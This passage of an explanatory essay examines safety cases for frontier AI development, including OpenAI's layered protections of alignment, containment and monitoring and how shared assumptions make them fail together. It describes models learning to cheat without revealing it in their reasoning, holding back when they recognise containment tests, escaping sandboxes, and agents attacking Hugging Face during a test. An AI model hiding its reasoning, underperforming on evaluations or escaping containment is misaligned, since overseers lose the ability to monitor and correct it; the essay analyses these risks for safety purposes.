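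OpenAI's risk levels roughly match the two claims. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. AISI's results support that rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

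Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model's capability level determines when it needs safeguards. A model with High capability needs them before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Developers can still make inability arguments for weaker models, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at Zero Energy would not be enough on their own to support one. Many real networks are easier to attack, so the tests have to include easy targets as well as hard ones. AISI's mistaken prediction also shows why developers should be careful about arguing in advance that their next model will be too weak to be dangerous.

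### Safety cases for training

When a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to do harm, it has to argue that its protections will work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI would like this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, a goal it calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

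The proposal has three parts. The purposes in this table follow Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, while the last column spells out what each part seems to need:

| Protection | Purpose | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make harmful or unauthorised actions less likely | The model behaves elsewhere as it does in tests |
| Containment | Limit what the model can access or affect | The model cannot find a way out that the testers missed |
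| Monitoring | Detect concerning behaviour so that people can respond | The model's reasoning and actions reveal the problem in time |

One recommendation concerns a conflict between the first and last rows. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI does not want automated graders to see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader saw it and gave lower rewards whenever the model wrote that it was going to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing about it. The model would then look better aligned, but the monitors would have lost their best evidence. Similarly, the hospital's heavier door contained infection better but muffled the alarm.

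The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's researchers also had to link every research job that uses AI agents to an approved safety case. If many jobs rely on the same safety case, someone has to check that each new job fits the context the case was written for. For instance, a case for agents that solve mathematics problems may not cover agents that test security software.

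### Different protections at different stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company relies on different protections as a model moves towards release. Some details about internal use come from a summary on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts what a program can reach.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on more heavily |
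|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Parts of the internet, the company's code and its internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| Public release | In some products, the user's own computer | Alignment and system-level controls |

The safety argument therefore has to change at each stage, even if the model stays the same. During research, OpenAI can argue that the sandbox limits what a badly behaved model could do. Much of that argument no longer applies once staff give the model access to the internet and the company's code, just as the insulin pump's argument about nurses did not apply in a patient's home. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, which gives someone a chance to notice that the earlier argument no longer holds.

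OpenAI acknowledges limits in each of its main protections. It cannot yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm during research. In July 2026 its agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, which showed that developers could not rely on containment alone. Monitoring depends on how much the model's reasoning and actions reveal. The company's answer is "defense in depth", which uses several layers to reduce dependence on any one. How much this helps depends on whether the layers can fail together.

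### Three layers and one shared assumption

Suppose that a model attempts a dangerous action, and that each of three layers fails to stop it 1 time in 20. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

(1/20)³ = 1/8,000

Now suppose that all three layers rely on the same assumption, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is false. If it is false, all three fail. If it is true, they fail independently as before. The chance that the action succeeds is then

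1/100 + 99/100 × 1/8,000 ≈ 1/99

The risk is about 80 times as high as the first calculation suggested, although each layer's own failure rate has barely changed. The next table shows how little the usual improvements would help:

| Change to the protections | Chance that all layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 99 |
| Add a fourth layer that relies on the same assumption | 1 in 100 |
| Improve the three layers so that each fails 1 time in 100 while the assumption holds | 1 in 100 |
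| Reduce the chance that the assumption is false to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 889 |

The figure of 1 in 99 is an average of two very different situations, and neither would produce one success in every 99 attempts. If the assumption is true, about one attempt in 8,000 succeeds, and if it is false, every attempt does. A few hundred blocked attempts would be good evidence that the assumption is true, but only for the model and conditions tested. It could be false for a new model as soon as that model is introduced.

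A shared weakness can be serious without defeating any layer completely. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that some common factor raises each layer's failure rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2. Overall, all three layers fail together about 1 time in 79, which is worse than in the first example. A reviewer who looked only for a single fault that could disable everything, like the overflow on Ariane 5, would miss this.

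### What the layers have in common

Hobbs and colleagues (2025) discuss single factors that weaken several branches of an argument at once. For a frontier model, the most obvious such factor is its capability. A model that is better at breaking into networks may also be better at getting out of a sandbox. OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published by the Greek technology site InfoCom. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that more capable models are better at noticing when a test is artificial, so the evidence for alignment may also become less reliable. A company that trains a stronger model and keeps the same protections could therefore weaken the sandbox, the monitoring and the evidence for alignment together.

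The ability to recognise tests could by itself be a shared weakness. OpenAI tests its containment partly by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. This is sensible because a weaker attacker would prove little, but the test is informative only if the models try as hard as they can. If they recognised the exercise and held back, the sandbox would look stronger than it is. The case for containment would then partly depend on the models' alignment, although OpenAI relies on containment during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. Human testers would avoid this weakness, at least for attacks that people are skilled enough to attempt.

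The evidence on how models behave when they recognise tests is mixed. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, and found that they respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests, although one would expect the opposite. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in ordinary use, so such tests can help a developer choose between two models. They are a weaker basis for estimating a rate such as 1 in 20, because the rate in ordinary use may be higher or lower than in tests.

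One layer can also weaken another, as in Uber's test cars, where good software made the operator less attentive. Engineers who trust the monitors may take longer to repair a gap in the sandbox, and people watching the monitors may ignore an alert because they trust the sandbox. Each group would have a reasonable argument about its own layer. To find the problem, someone would have to ask each team what it expects the other layers to do.

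### One safety case or one for each stage

Developers and researchers increasingly describe separate safety cases for separate stages of an AI model's development. Feakins and colleagues object to this, criticising a proposal by Hilton and colleagues that includes a "pretraining safety case" for the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Feakins and colleagues argue that the stages affect one another too much for separate cases, and that a safety case is valuable because it lets people assess the whole system.

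Feakins and colleagues also criticise researchers who concentrate on the decision to release a model. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has shown only that it could not find a problem. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. For AI, these decisions include what data to leave out of training, so that a model learns less about weapons, and whether to choose a design that performs better but reasons in a way people cannot follow.

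The choice of design shows how separate safety cases could fail together. Suppose a company picks the design whose reasoning is harder to follow. The team writing the pretraining case reasonably accepts it because the model will have no tools at that stage and staff will keep it in a sandbox. A year later, another team writing the case for release wants to rely on monitors that read the model's reasoning, but nobody can read it, and changing the design would mean training another model. The earlier case contained no false statements about pretraining, but its writers had no reason to ask what the later one would require.

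Developers also have good reasons to write a case before each stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes that they should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as why it is safe enough to release. A case written just before release comes too late to inform the decision to start training. The need for an earlier case has become more urgent because, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge during development itself. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were still in the company's testing programme. OpenAI also relies on different protections at each stage, so a single argument would have to change from one stage to the next.

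Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed a different division. InfoCom reports that they want companies to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This would tie the safety case to the change most likely to weaken several protections at once, whatever stage the model had reached. It would also require a reliable measure of capability, and OpenAI's preferred measure is hard to compare between companies.

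These are reasons for several decisions, each with its own approval, but they do not require arguments that ignore one another. Feakins and colleagues' objection would lose much of its force if the cases had interfaces like those of the avionics modules. The training case would state what later cases may rely on and under what conditions, and the people writing the release case would state early what they expect to need. An invented example might look like this:

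| Claim in the training case | Can the release case rely on it? |
|---|---|
| No automated grader ever saw the model's reasoning | Yes, as one reason to think that monitors can learn from what they read |
| The sandbox kept the model off the internet | No, because users will give the model internet access |
| Monitors caught nearly every unauthorised action | Only if such actions look similar outside the training tasks |

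The company would also have to use information from deployment in its decisions about training. If the released model starts doing something the monitors missed during training, the third claim is in doubt for any new model the company is training under the same case. The company would then have to decide whether to continue that training run.

Feakins and colleagues also raise a concern that interfaces would not address. They argue that an organisation's culture matters more as models become more capable and less transparent, because safety then depends more on the people around the model. Hilton and colleagues, they note, seem to treat arguments about culture as relevant only to less capable systems. General Motors had a written limit for its ignition switch, and the switch failed a test, but an engineer approved it anyway. Similarly, a monitor's alert is useful only if someone at the AI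 company is willing to stop an expensive training run because of it.
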